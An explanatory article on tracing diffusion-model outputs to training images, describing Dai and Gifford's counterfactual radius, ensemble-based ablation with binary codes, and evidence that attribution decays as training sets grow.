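# Tracing images from diffusion models to their training images, and why it fails as training sets grow

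## What it means to trace a generated image to its sources

Diffusion models, the AI systems behind most current image generators, learn from large collections of pictures. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, August 2026) reported that many of the images these models make have no single identifiable source in those collections. Once a model has learned from enough pictures, removing any one of them, everything by one artist, or every photograph of one person often leaves a given generated image almost unchanged.

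In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists working at MIT, proposed a way to identify the training images that most influence an output. When they refined the method and ran it on larger collections of images, they found less and less to identify, a pattern they now call *attribution decay*.

The result is easy to misread because "this image came from that one" can mean several things. Telling them apart requires a little knowledge of how the models work.

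### How a diffusion model learns and makes images

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard recipe. Training draws pictures from the *training set*, meaning all the images the model learns from. For each picture the training program picks a random step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000, draws a field of random noise $\epsilon$ (an independent bell-curve value for every pixel and colour), and blends the two:

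$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The picture is therefore slightly grainy at low $t$ and close to pure static at high $t$. The network takes in $x_t$, $t$ and, in a text-to-image system, the picture's caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the real $\epsilon$.

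During training, each image slightly changes the same weights that every other image changes, so no part of an ordinary trained network corresponds to a particular image. Tracing therefore usually requires an experiment rather than just inspecting the model.

Generation runs in the other direction. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats for every step down to $t=1$. In Ho and colleagues' version each pass except the last also adds a little fresh noise:

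$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's estimate, $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of $\bar\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is the fresh noise. Coarse structure appears first and detail later. The network receives the prompt at each pass, and an extra term called guidance steers the result towards it, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

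### Comparing two models on the same image

Chance enters this process only through the noise. Hold the noise, the prompt, the settings and the network fixed, and the arithmetic gives the same picture every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. (In practice software derives the noise from a single number, the seed, so anyone who wants to regenerate an image needs the seed and the exact version of the model.)

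The noise used to generate an image has two parts, the starting noise and the fresh noise added during generation, and it matters which one a test controls. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) compared two face models trained on different photographs. When both models received the same sequence of fresh noise, their outputs had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. With different fresh noise, the average was 0.02. The starting noise had little effect, as sharing it or not moved the similarity only between 0.93 and 0.89.

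That holds for samplers that add noise as they go. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed that the same trained network also works with a sampling rule that adds no noise, so that the starting noise alone determines the image. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used such a rule and found that diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures, trained on the same data, turned the same starting noise into nearly identical images. They found no such agreement in the older image generators they tested, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders.

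This agreement makes a what-if comparison informative. The comparison uses one model trained on the full training set and another trained on the same set minus one *unit*, which may be a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. Both models get the same noise and prompt. The second model's picture is the *counterfactual image*, and its distance from the original shows how much the missing unit mattered. The distance would not show this if the two models gave unrelated pictures anyway. Dai and Gifford repeat the comparison for every unit and record the largest distance, the *counterfactual radius*. Some randomness remains outside the experimenter's control, so the practical test is whether the two pictures are similar, not identical.

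### Membership, copying and influence

For example, in the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford took an image generated by a model trained on 50,000 artworks and measured its distance, pixel by pixel, from every picture in the training set. The closest was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones.

The researchers assembled the training set, so they could confirm that it included the painting. Outsiders often have no list of a commercial model's training images and must use the model's behaviour to infer whether an image was among them, a technique known as membership inference. But the painting's presence in the set reveals very little about this particular output, because it is equally true for every other image the model makes.

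Deciding whether the generated image is a copy of the painting requires a measure of likeness and a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, score pairs of images with a network built for copy detection, and count an output as new if no training image scores above 0.6 against it. They add that pairs above 0.4 already look very much alike. The search that found the Jones painting had no cut-off, so it would return a closest match for any image, however poor the match. Dai and Gifford present the painting as the nearest picture in the set and do not call the output a copy, so on their evidence it is not one. They cite earlier work in which models trained on about a billion images did produce near-identical copies of training images, a failure called *memorisation*, about once in a million outputs.

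*Would the image have been different without the painting?* Dai and Gifford removed everything by Jones, not only this painting, and regenerated the image. It was largely unchanged, so the answer is again no. They count an output as attributable to a unit if, all else equal, leaving out that unit would have changed the output, and as *unattributable* if no unit's removal would change it. For this definition they cite the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 account of causation is based on what would have happened without the cause.

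The same test can come out the other way. For an image from a model trained on only 1,336 artworks, the nearest match was a 15th-century picture, *Man in Prayer*, whose painter was Robert Campin or else Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the generated image significantly. (The doubt over who painted it is a reminder that an "artist" in these tests is whatever the catalogue lists under a name.)

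So a work can be in the training set without having been copied or having made a difference to the image. A model can also copy a work that is not in its training set. In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, an article for *The Art Newspaper*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai about a model whose training set contains nothing by David Hockney. Dai called such cases speculative, but thought the model could still produce something resembling Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or other derivative pictures.

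Large groups of training images often influence what a model generates without being copied. In an earlier experiment in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) removed all images of one numeral at a time from a collection of handwritten digits. The models then generated that numeral less often, so the removed images had mattered as a group, whether or not any output had reproduced one of them.

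The definition rules out only one combination, influence without membership, because removing a picture that was never in the training set changes nothing. The definition therefore misses indirect influence. In the Hockney case, the painting would have shaped the output through its imitations, but a test that removes one work at a time would measure no influence from it.

Which of these questions matters depends on the complaint. Yavuz separates holding a user accountable for an output from holding a company accountable for how it trained its model, and points out that the company may still be at fault for its training even if the output can't be traced to particular training images.

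### Resemblance and causal influence

Someone who calls a generated picture "obviously taken from" a painting usually means that the two look alike, which anyone can judge by comparing them. Whether the painting influenced the picture depends on how the picture was made, and comparing the two can't settle that.

In a 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford tested how closely a training image's resemblance to a generated image matches its influence on that image. They trained a model on 384 small images, then trained 384 more models, each without one of those images. For each of 1,024 generated images, they ranked the training images once by resemblance to the output and once by how much the output changed when each was left out. The top eight images on the two lists overlapped by at least one in 283 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Resemblance was therefore some guide to influence,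 but in nearly three-quarters of cases the two top eights had no images in common, even with only 384 candidates.

With larger training sets, a close match can be even weaker evidence that a training image was a source of the generated one. For a model trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found training images very close to the generated ones, removed them, and saw no perceptible change in the generated images. This result is easier to get with digits, since thousands of people write a 7 in much the same way.

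Duplicates could produce the same effect with more distinctive pictures. LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, contains an estimated 700 million duplicates, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025). If a model reproduces a picture that appears fifty times in its training set, the output may well stay the same after one copy is removed. A removal test on that copy alone would then show no influence, even though the output was a copy of the picture. A meaningful test has to remove every version of the work.

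Resemblance alone cannot show whether a generated image was copied from a training image. Reliable attribution would offer a way to tell whether a likeness is "due to copying or coincidence", according to James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell quoted in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026).

### The image collections behind the evidence

Most of the experiments on tracing use a few public collections, and the results depend heavily on their size.

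- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, according to *Cyclic image generation using chaotic dynamics* (2024).
- Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 greyscale product pictures from the online shop Zalando, which Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) describe in *Fashion-MNIST*.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, all colour photographs 32 pixels square, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has a hundred classes.
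- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of 8,192 celebrities.
- MetFaces has 1,336 faces, which Karras and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, cropped from paintings, drawings and statues in the Metropolitan Museum's online collection. Dai and Gifford sort them by 744 artists.
- ArtBench has 60,000 artworks in ten styles, mostly paintings, as Liao, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *The ArtBench Dataset*. The 50,000 that Dai and Gifford use come from 2,108 artists.
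- LAION-5B has 5.85 billion images with captions, 2.32 billion of them in English. Schuhmann and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, built it for training large models and used it to reproduce Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion.

The 2026 study drew on all of these except LAION-5B, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, about six thousand times as many as the largest set on which Dai and Gifford ran the removal test.

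## Removing one source and regenerating the image

Comparing a generated image with its counterfactual images is the most direct way to find out whether any training image influenced it, and researchers judge methods that need less computation against this removal test. For one generated image, the test works as follows.

1. Divide the training set into units: single images, people or artists.
2. Generate the image with the full model, and keep the prompt, the settings and all the noise.
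3. Take one unit out of the training set and build the model again without it.
4. Generate from the new model with the same prompt, settings and noise. The result is the counterfactual image for that unit.
5. Measure the distance between the two pictures.
6. Put the unit back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other unit.

The largest distance is the counterfactual radius:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y'_i)$$

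Here $y$ is the original image, $y'_i$ is the counterfactual image without unit $i$, and $d$ is the distance. Dai and Gifford call the whole set of counterfactual images the *counterfactual universe* of $y$. A small radius means that removing any single unit leaves the image roughly unchanged. A large radius means that at least one removal changed the image, and the individual distances show which.

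In their 2024 preprint, Dai and Gifford proposed calling an image nearly unattributable when its radius falls below a threshold chosen to suit the purpose.

Any division of the training set into units is mathematically valid, but the choice determines which influences the test can detect. *GUDA* (2026), which studies the removal of whole groups, uses object classes or artistic styles as units. A style may well matter to an image even when no single painter does. As Dai and Gifford point out, someone could treat the entire training set as one unit and correctly attribute every image to it, which would be useless. The test misses the influence of duplicate images, and it can miss whole units for the same reason. If two painters' works could each substitute for the other's, it detects no influence from either.

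Step 4 relies on the close agreement between separately trained diffusion models. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) used the same agreement for an evaluation in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. They removed the training images that their own method ranked as most influential, retrained the model, regenerated the image from the same seed and measured how much it had changed. Retraining might change the image whichever training images were removed, so this test needs a control. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes one, in which removing randomly chosen training images left the regenerated images almost indistinguishable from the originals.

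### Measuring the distance

Dai and Gifford mainly compare images by Euclidean distance. They scale every image to 256 by 256 pixels and copy the single channel of grey images into red, green and blue, so each image becomes a list of 196,608 numbers. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists.

Pixel distance is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores the content of the images. Shifting a picture of a striped shirt sideways by one stripe's width produces a large distance, though nobody would call the result a different picture. Redrawing the mouth in a portrait may turn it into a picture of someone else, yet the distance stays small.

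Dai and Gifford therefore repeat their measurements with three distances that rely on trained networks. OpenCLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on pictures alone) each turn an image into a list of numbers describing its content, and the distance depends on the angle between two such lists. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two pictures. A finding that holds for all four distances is unlikely to result from the choice of measure. Their scales differ, so a radius means little without knowing which distance was used.

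### The cost of retraining

For $N$ units the test takes $N+1$ models, one trained on everything and one for each removal. The same arithmetic applies to the general form of the test, the *leave-one-out effect*, which *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines as the change in any chosen score $\mathcal V$ when training example $i$ is missing:

$$\Delta_i=\mathcal V(x;\theta_{\mathcal D\setminus i})-\mathcal V(x;\theta_{\mathcal D})$$

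Here $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ is the model trained on the full set, and $\theta_{\mathcal D\setminus i}$ is the model retrained without example $i$. The paper calls repeating this retraining for every example "computationally prohibitive".

ArtBench contains work by 2,108 artists, and Dai and Gifford took up to a few days to train a single model on it. Removing each artist in turn would require 2,109 models, including one trained on the full dataset. At two days each, training them one after another would take more than eleven years.

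### Giving each unit a code

Dai and Gifford avoid the retraining with a *diffusion ensemble*, a set of complete diffusion models (components), each trained independently on its own selection of the units. For any given unit, some components never train on it. Switching off every component that did, which they call *ablation*, leaves a working model that has learned nothing from that unit.

It is difficult to remove one unit without losing others. Giving each unit its own component would work, but it needs as many components as there are units. Dividing the units into separate batches, with one component per batch, needs fewer components, but switching off a component then loses its whole batch.

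The solution is to let the selections overlap in a pattern. Each unit gets a binary code, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per component, and component $i$ trains on the unit only if digit $i$ is 1. No two units share a code, and every code has the same number of 1s. With four components and two 1s per code, there are six codes:

| Unit | Code | Components that train on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
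| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 |

Switching off components 1 and 2 erases A. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so these two components together still cover the other five units.

This always works because switching off the components for unit $s$ never erases another unit $s'$. If it did, every component that trained on $s'$ would also have trained on $s$. Both codes have the same number of 1s, so the two sets of components would be identical and the units would share a code, which the rules forbid.

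Every code must have the same number of 1s. If one unit had the code 1100 and another had 1000, switching off components 1 and 2 to erase the first would also erase the second.

The supply of codes grows very fast. With $n$ components and $h$ 1s per code there are $\binom{n}{h}$ of them, and a theorem that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928 implies that making half the digits 1s gives the most. Most of the ensembles in Dai and Gifford's 2024 preprint have 22 components, which allow

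$$\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432$$

codes, more than four for every training photograph in CelebA. Each extra component roughly doubles the number, so 33 components would be enough for a billion units.

That solves the training problem, but generation still takes a lot of compute. The full universe of one image takes one regeneration per unit, and each regeneration now runs eleven networks instead of one at every step. With 50,000 units, this took up to a few days. The preprint has complete universes for only six generated images from each ensemble trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

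### Making one picture with many models

At each generation step, every active component receives the same noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. The program averages the estimates:

$$\bar\epsilon(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\epsilon_{\theta_i}(x_t,t)$$

Here $K$ is the set of components still switched on. The average replaces the single network's estimate in the ordinary sampling formula, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The components therefore generate one image together from start to finish, rather than each producing an image to be blended afterward.

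Averaging separately trained diffusion models gives a coherent image because the models turn the same noise into very similar images. This was not obvious in advance because, as Dai and Gifford noted in 2023, two image generators can produce the same range of pictures and still turn the same noise into quite different ones. An average of the two might then resemble neither.

In 2024, Dai and Gifford checked image quality by training a single model on each training set and comparing Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores. FID measures how far the overall statistics of a batch of generated images are from those of real images, so lower scores are better.

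| Training set | Images | Ensemble FID | Single-model FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | 8,192 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| MetFaces | 1,336 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| ArtBench | 50,000 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The ensembles did worse on small training sets and as well or better on larger ones. The 2026 comparison with 24 single models showed the same pattern. The two scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. The clearest visible failure was on MetFaces, where the ensemble's faces were noticeably blurrier.

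An independent study, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), got less favourable results. Averaging five models that had each trained on all of CIFAR-10 gave an FID of 4.98, worse than the 4.79 of a typical single model. When each model's training left out two of the ten classes, the average scored 7.13. This split is harsher than Dai and Gifford's, in which each CIFAR model trains on about half of the images, drawn from every class. The two studies calculate FID differently, so their scores can't be compared with each other. These results suggest that an ensemble is good enough for experiments, but image quality alone gives a company little reason to build one.

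### A shortcut that skips the regeneration

For searches across a whole training set, Dai and Gifford use an approximation that they call *differential ablation*. Give each component a weight $c_i$, so that the ensemble's noise estimate is $\frac1n\sum_i c_i\,\epsilon_{\theta_i}$. With every weight at 1 this is the full ensemble. Setting half the weights to 0 and the other half to 2 switches off half the components and keeps the average correct for the rest. The generated image $y$ is then a function of the weights, and for weights near 1 a straight-line estimate is good:

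$$y(c)\approx y(u)+J\,(c-u)$$

Here $u$ is the list of 1s, and the Jacobian $J$ is a table with one column per component. Each column lists how fast each pixel's value changes as that component's weight increases. In the four-component example, erasing unit A means $c=(0,0,2,2)$, so $c-u=(-1,-1,1,1)$. The estimated change in the picture is the sum of the last two columns minus the sum of the first two.

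With 22 components, the program computes 22 columns for each generated image and then needs one quick multiplication per unit. This made it practical to rank every unit for 1,000 images from each of 23 ensembles.

A straight-line estimate is reliable for small changes, but switching off half an ensemble is a large change. Dai and Gifford report that the estimates correlate well with real ablation, but a comparison with retraining is a reason for caution.

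### Checking ablation against retraining

When the training set is very small, researchers can both retrain a model without an image and ablate that image from an ensemble. For the 384-image experiment in their 2024 preprint, Dai and Gifford gave every retrained model the same initial weights and order of training batches, and replaced the removed image with a black square so that nothing else would differ. They also trained a 16-component ensemble on the same images and ablated each image in turn.

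With retraining, the eight most influential training images overlapped with the eight nearest in pixel distance for 283 of the 1,024 generated images. With ablation, they overlapped for 272. The number expected by chance is 159, with a standard deviation of 12, so both methods are far above chance and the difference between them is small. The difference is a little larger when OpenCLIP picks the nearest images, with 273 overlaps for retraining and 236 for ablation.

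The comparison is indirect, however. The ensemble and the single models generate different pictures, so Dai and Gifford could not set their counterfactual images side by side, and compared each method with visual resemblance instead. Two methods can agree equally often with a third list and still name different images. A coarser check on whole classes was more direct. When they removed all the images of one class, ablation and retraining cut the number of generated images of that class by similar amounts. (In 2026 they also retrained 1,282 models, to make sure that the decline in the radius with size does not come from ablation.)

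The shortcut's top eight overlapped with the nearest images in 838 of the 1,024 cases, about three times as often as either exact method's. Dai and Gifford warn against judging a method's accuracy by how well its results agree with resemblance. Someone who checked the results by eye would find the shortcut the most convincing of the three methods, though it behaves least like retraining.

### What halving the ensemble does to the picture

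When every 22-digit code has eleven 1s, removing any unit switches off half the ensemble. That alone may change the image, whatever the unit contained.

Dai and Gifford raised this problem themselves in 2023. They trained an ensemble of seven components on seven of the ten numerals. They treated each numeral as a single source and used it to train three components, so removing a numeral left four components. When they removed the numeral shown in a generated picture, the regenerated picture showed something else 93% of the time. When they removed a different numeral, the picture still changed to another numeral 43% of the time. They could not tell how much of the 43% came from the removed numeral's influence and how much from shrinking the ensemble.

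Larger ensembles should be less affected by losing components. The same paper built ensembles up one component at a time, with the noise held fixed, and each addition tended to change the image less than the one before. Going from 22 components to 11 therefore probably has a smaller effect than going from seven to four.

A second side effect is uneven coverage. In the six-unit example, once A is gone, both surviving components were trained on F, while B, C, D and E were each used to train only one, so F has more influence than they do. In a 22-component ensemble, a unit whose code shares ten of its eleven 1s with the erased unit's code was used to train just one of the eleven surviving components. If Dai and Gifford assign codes to 50,000 units at random, each removal affects about nine other units this way, and their influence nearly disappears along with that of the unit under test.

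No cheap code avoids this. Dai and Gifford proved that keeping the remaining units equally represented after every removal takes at least as many components as units. (The seven-numeral experiment met that condition, with seven components for seven units, so uneven coverage cannot explain its 43%.)

Changing weights in this way matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared removing a training example with changing its weight, using a Fashion-MNIST classifier simple enough to give exact answers. The two interventions ranked the examples differently. Ablation combines them, because it removes one unit and reweights the others.

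A similar problem arises in random forests, which average many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. *A Comparison of Resampling and Recursive Partitioning Methods in Random Forest* (2017) describes one way to estimate a forest's uncertainty, which is much like ablation: average only the trees whose resamples lack a given observation. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) found that this method suffers from "considerable Monte Carlo bias", meaning error from using a limited number of trees, and offered a correction. The counterfactual radius includes no such correction.

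The radius is probably too large more often than too small, because removing components itself changes the image, and taking the largest of thousands of distances selects the most extreme chance change. A small radius is therefore better evidence of no influence than a large one is of influence. One effect may make the radius too small. If only some of the components reproduce a training image, averaging dilutes the copy, so an ensemble might copy less than a single model trained on everything.

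Codes with fewer 1s would reduce the damage. For one ensemble of 20 components, Dai and Gifford trained each component on only a tenth of the data, so erasing a unit removed two components instead of ten. But each component then learns from far fewer images, and only 190 codes are available, so they had to sort nearly 60,000 digits into 190 units.

Gifford told MIT that ablation is the first exact method for deleting training data efficiently on a large scale. The deletion is exact because no remaining component has trained on the deleted unit, but the change in the picture mixes the unit's influence with the side effects of deleting it. The ensembles for faces and art work on compressed images, and most of them use the ready-made compressor from Stable Diffusion, whose training data may have included some of the same pictures, so some influence of a deleted unit could remain. For CelebA,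 Dai and Gifford also trained their own compressor on photographs outside the ensembles' training sets, which avoids this problem for the ensembles that use it.

### Models that nobody can ablate

Commercial image generators are not built this way. A single network trained on everything has no components to switch off. In 2023 Dai and Gifford estimated that an ensemble might take 10 to 50 times the resources to train and run, and noted that its makers must design it for ablation from the start. Gifford argues that companies should revise their models to support ablation if they want to show that the models' outputs don't derive from particular people or works.

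The company that made the model could still run the retraining version of the test on a picture that already exists. A complaint that names one artist doesn't require $N+1$ models. The company would have to retrain once without that artist's work and once without an equal number of randomly chosen images, to learn how much the picture changes anyway. These two full training runs would test only the named artist, so they would not yield a counterfactual radius. An outsider without the training set can't run the test.

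## What happens to the removal test as training sets grow

With ablation, the removal test takes little enough compute to repeat on training sets of very different sizes. For the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 diffusion ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from the seven public collections. They generated 25 to 100 images from each ensemble and calculated the average counterfactual radius of those images. Ensembles trained on more images tended to have smaller average radii.

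The averages roughly follow an inverse power law:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}}\approx C\,N^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, and $C$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, every tenfold increase in the training set shrinks the radius by the same proportion. If $b$ were 0.2, for example, ten times as many images would cut the radius by 37%, and a hundred times as many would cut it by 60%. The decline is gradual, so images don't suddenly become unattributable at a particular training set size.

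The law fits pixel distance better than OpenCLIP distance. Training set size accounts for 85% of the variation between ensembles with pixel distance ($R^2=0.85$, calculated on logarithms) and 59% with OpenCLIP ($R^2=0.59$). With either distance, a slope as steep as the one measured would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries if size made no difference.

The kind of picture, and not only the number of pictures, may explain part of the fit. In the ensembles listed in Dai and Gifford's 2024 preprint, the training sets of digits and clothing had at most 8,192 images, while the largest sets held photographs and paintings. Shifting a pen stroke in a white-on-black digit switches many pixels between black and white, but a similar shift in a softly lit face changes pixels much less. The radius could therefore fall along the line for reasons unrelated to $N$, so comparisons within a single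 collection are better evidence.

### Images, people and artists

In 16 of the 24 ensembles, each unit was a single image. In the six trained on photographs of people, a unit was every image of one person, and in the two trained on art, it was every work by one artist. For each kind of unit, Dai and Gifford compared the radii at the smallest and largest training set sizes using the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the radii together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower.

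The radii were lower with the largest training set for all three kinds of unit. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was below $10^{-4}$ for images, $10^{-53}$ for people and $10^{-22}$ for artists. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences, but the p-values don't measure how far the radii fell.

Even deleting all of a celebrity's photographs from CelebA, about 20 images, usually left a generated face much as it was.

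The experiment on artists has a weaker design. It compares only two ensembles, one trained on the faces of MetFaces and the other on the far larger and more varied ArtBench. The MetFaces ensemble also produced blurrier images, and removing one artist took out an average of 0.13% of MetFaces but only 0.05% of ArtBench. Any of these differences could affect the radius, so the claim about artists depends partly on the same pattern appearing for images and people.

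### Testing other explanations

Dai and Gifford ran five further comparisons to test whether something other than the amount of data was shrinking the radius. Each used one collection and 100 generated images at each training set size.

| Possible explanation or complication | What they did | Collection and sizes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation itself causes the fall | Retrained every model from scratch | MNIST, 256 and 1,024 | below $10^{-4}$ |
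| Each removal takes a smaller share of the data | Always divided the data into 96 units | MNIST, 256 to 8,192 | below $10^{-16}$ |
| Models see each image in a small set more often | Trained for the same number of passes | CelebA, 10,627 and 162,770 | below $10^{-12}$ (pixels), 0.002 (OpenCLIP) |
| Text prompts make some images matter more | Trained ensembles that take prompts | CelebA, 712 to 162,770 | below $10^{-21}$ |
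| Class labels do the same | Trained ensembles that take a label | MNIST, 256 to 8,192 | below $10^{-13}$ |

The radius fell every time.

Components trained on more data probably resemble one another more closely, so switching some of them off (ablation) would have smaller side effects. That alone could make the radius fall. Retraining has no such side effects. For two MNIST sets, of 256 and 1,024 images, Dai and Gifford trained one model on the full set and one with each image left out, 1,282 models in all. The radii were again smaller for the larger set, so ablation can't be the whole cause, at least over a fourfold increase in size.

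One image is 0.4% of a set of 256 but only about 0.01% of a set of 8,192, so the radius might shrink because each removal takes out a smaller share of the data. To control for this, the data was divided at random into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1%, which is two or three digits from the smallest set and about 85 from the largest. Removing 85 digits from the largest set still changed the output less than removing three from the smallest. However, this control only covers removing random digits, which have little in common. Removing the 1% of a collection that is one painter's work would be a harsher test.

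An epoch is one pass through the training set. Most of the ensembles that share a collection trained for about the same number of steps, so the models with small training sets saw each image many more times. That repetition alone might make individual images more influential. Training for equal epochs removes this difference, but then the model with 162,770 photographs trains for about 15 times as many steps as the one with 10,627. No experiment can hold both steps and epochs fixed while the training set grows. Dai and Gifford found a smaller radius for larger training sets whether they matched steps or epochs, though the evidence is much weaker when distance is measured with OpenCLIP than with pixels.

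A narrow request to a commercial generator might match only a few training images, each of which would then matter more. However, the ensembles that took text prompts or digit labels showed the same decline. Both were far simpler than a commercial system, since one generated only celebrity faces and the other only the ten numerals.

The decline also held with the LPIPS and DINOv2 distances, and Dai and Gifford got the same results when they repeated the retraining, class-label and fixed-share experiments on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence in their 2024 preprint was weaker. There they fitted the trend with four distances that rely on trained networks, and found p-values of 0.0002 for OpenCLIP, 0.02 for LPIPS, 0.06 for DINOv2 and 0.14 for a version of DINOv2 that compares pictures patch by patch and keeps the largest difference. This last distance is especially sensitive to a change in one part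 of a picture, so its weak trend suggests that a small detail might stay traceable after the picture as a whole no longer is. The 2026 study doesn't use that distance.

The radius fell even though the way it is defined tends to push it up as training sets grow. It is the largest of many distances, and a bigger training set usually has more units to remove, so there are more chances for one removal to produce an unusually large distance. Dai and Gifford also tracked the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distances, which depend much less on the number of units. These fell with size too, though the lower percentiles fell less. That makes sense if most removals made little difference even in small training sets, and growth mainly reduced the effect of the few that had mattered.

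### Images that no removal changes

A radius of exactly zero means every counterfactual image is identical to the original. This practically never happens with ordinary pixel values, because small differences that the experimenter can't control change at least one pixel. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on MNIST digits with every pixel rounded to black or white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 had a radius of zero.

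Those 14 are the only images in the study that are unattributable in the strict sense, about 0.4% of the digits generated. The rest may not be traceable in any useful way, since a single flipped pixel is enough to give a radius above zero.

The 20-component ensemble in this experiment had only 190 codes, so Dai and Gifford sorted the digits randomly into 190 groups, and each removal deleted about 316 digits at once. None of those groups was necessary for the 14 images. That is good evidence that no single digit was necessary either, although the experiment never removed one alone. Dai and Gifford had also deleted duplicates from the training set, so identical copies in other groups can't explain the zeros.

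They argue that this setting is more realistic than it looks, because each pixel in a digital picture can take only a limited number of values, around 17 million colours. An ordinary colour image could in principle have a radius of zero, but exact zeros should be far rarer because a change too small to flip a black pixel to white can easily shift a colour by one shade.

### How to read a radius

For colour pictures, it is hard to tell from pixel distance alone how large a radius must be before anyone would notice the change. Dividing the distance by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per value. With 196,608 values per image, the divisor is about 443.

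The result depends on the range of the pixel values, which Dai and Gifford don't state. Their project page plots the average radii on an axis marked at 10 and 100. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file, a radius of 100 would mean a typical change of less than a quarter of one brightness level, which would be invisible. But removals from their smaller training sets changed images visibly, so the values must run over a much shorter range, probably 0 to 1 or −1 to 1.

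If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture is 443. A radius of 100 then means a typical change of 0.23 per value, nearly a quarter of the way from black to white, and a radius of 7 means a typical change of 0.016, or about 4 levels out of 255. If values run from −1 to 1, the same radii correspond to changes half as large relative to the black-to-white range.

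A typical change is a fair summary only if the change is spread across the whole picture, and it can instead be concentrated in a small area. The digits are 32 pixels square after padding, so scaling them up turns each original pixel into an 8-by-8 block. Changing one original pixel by half the range from black to white produces a distance of about 7 on the 0-to-1 scale. A change of the same strength to an 8-by-8 patch of a portrait produces the same distance, and is enough to alter an eye. A radius of 7 can therefore mean a faint, even shift that nobody would see, or a small alteration that anyone comparing the two pictures could point to.

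You can tell which it is by looking at the most distant counterfactual image. The preprint shows example images beside their furthest counterfactuals at several radii, and these are a better guide than the number alone.

### Extending the line to commercial scale

In 2024 Dai and Gifford extended their fitted line to 100 million images and got an average radius of about 7. They compared this with their example pictures and judged it imperceptible.

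The fitted line covers a 636-fold range of training set sizes, and the prediction for 100 million images extends it by another factor of 614. Some commercial models are trained on roughly one billion images, which is ten times larger still. The trend may well continue for a while beyond the fitted range, but two things could change it.

The line could flatten, because some of the distance between an image and its counterfactuals comes from switching off half the ensemble and from uncontrollable differences, and more data may not remove all of it. The measured radius at 100 million images would then be above 7, but not because any training image mattered more.

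Network size is a more serious problem. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford used one network size for digits, clothing, faces and the smaller art collections, and a larger one for CIFAR and the full ArtBench set. Within a collection, they kept the network the same as the training set grew, so it had less capacity per image. Companies tend to enlarge their networks along with their data. A larger network can retain more about each image, so influence could fade more slowly in commercial models than the line predicts.

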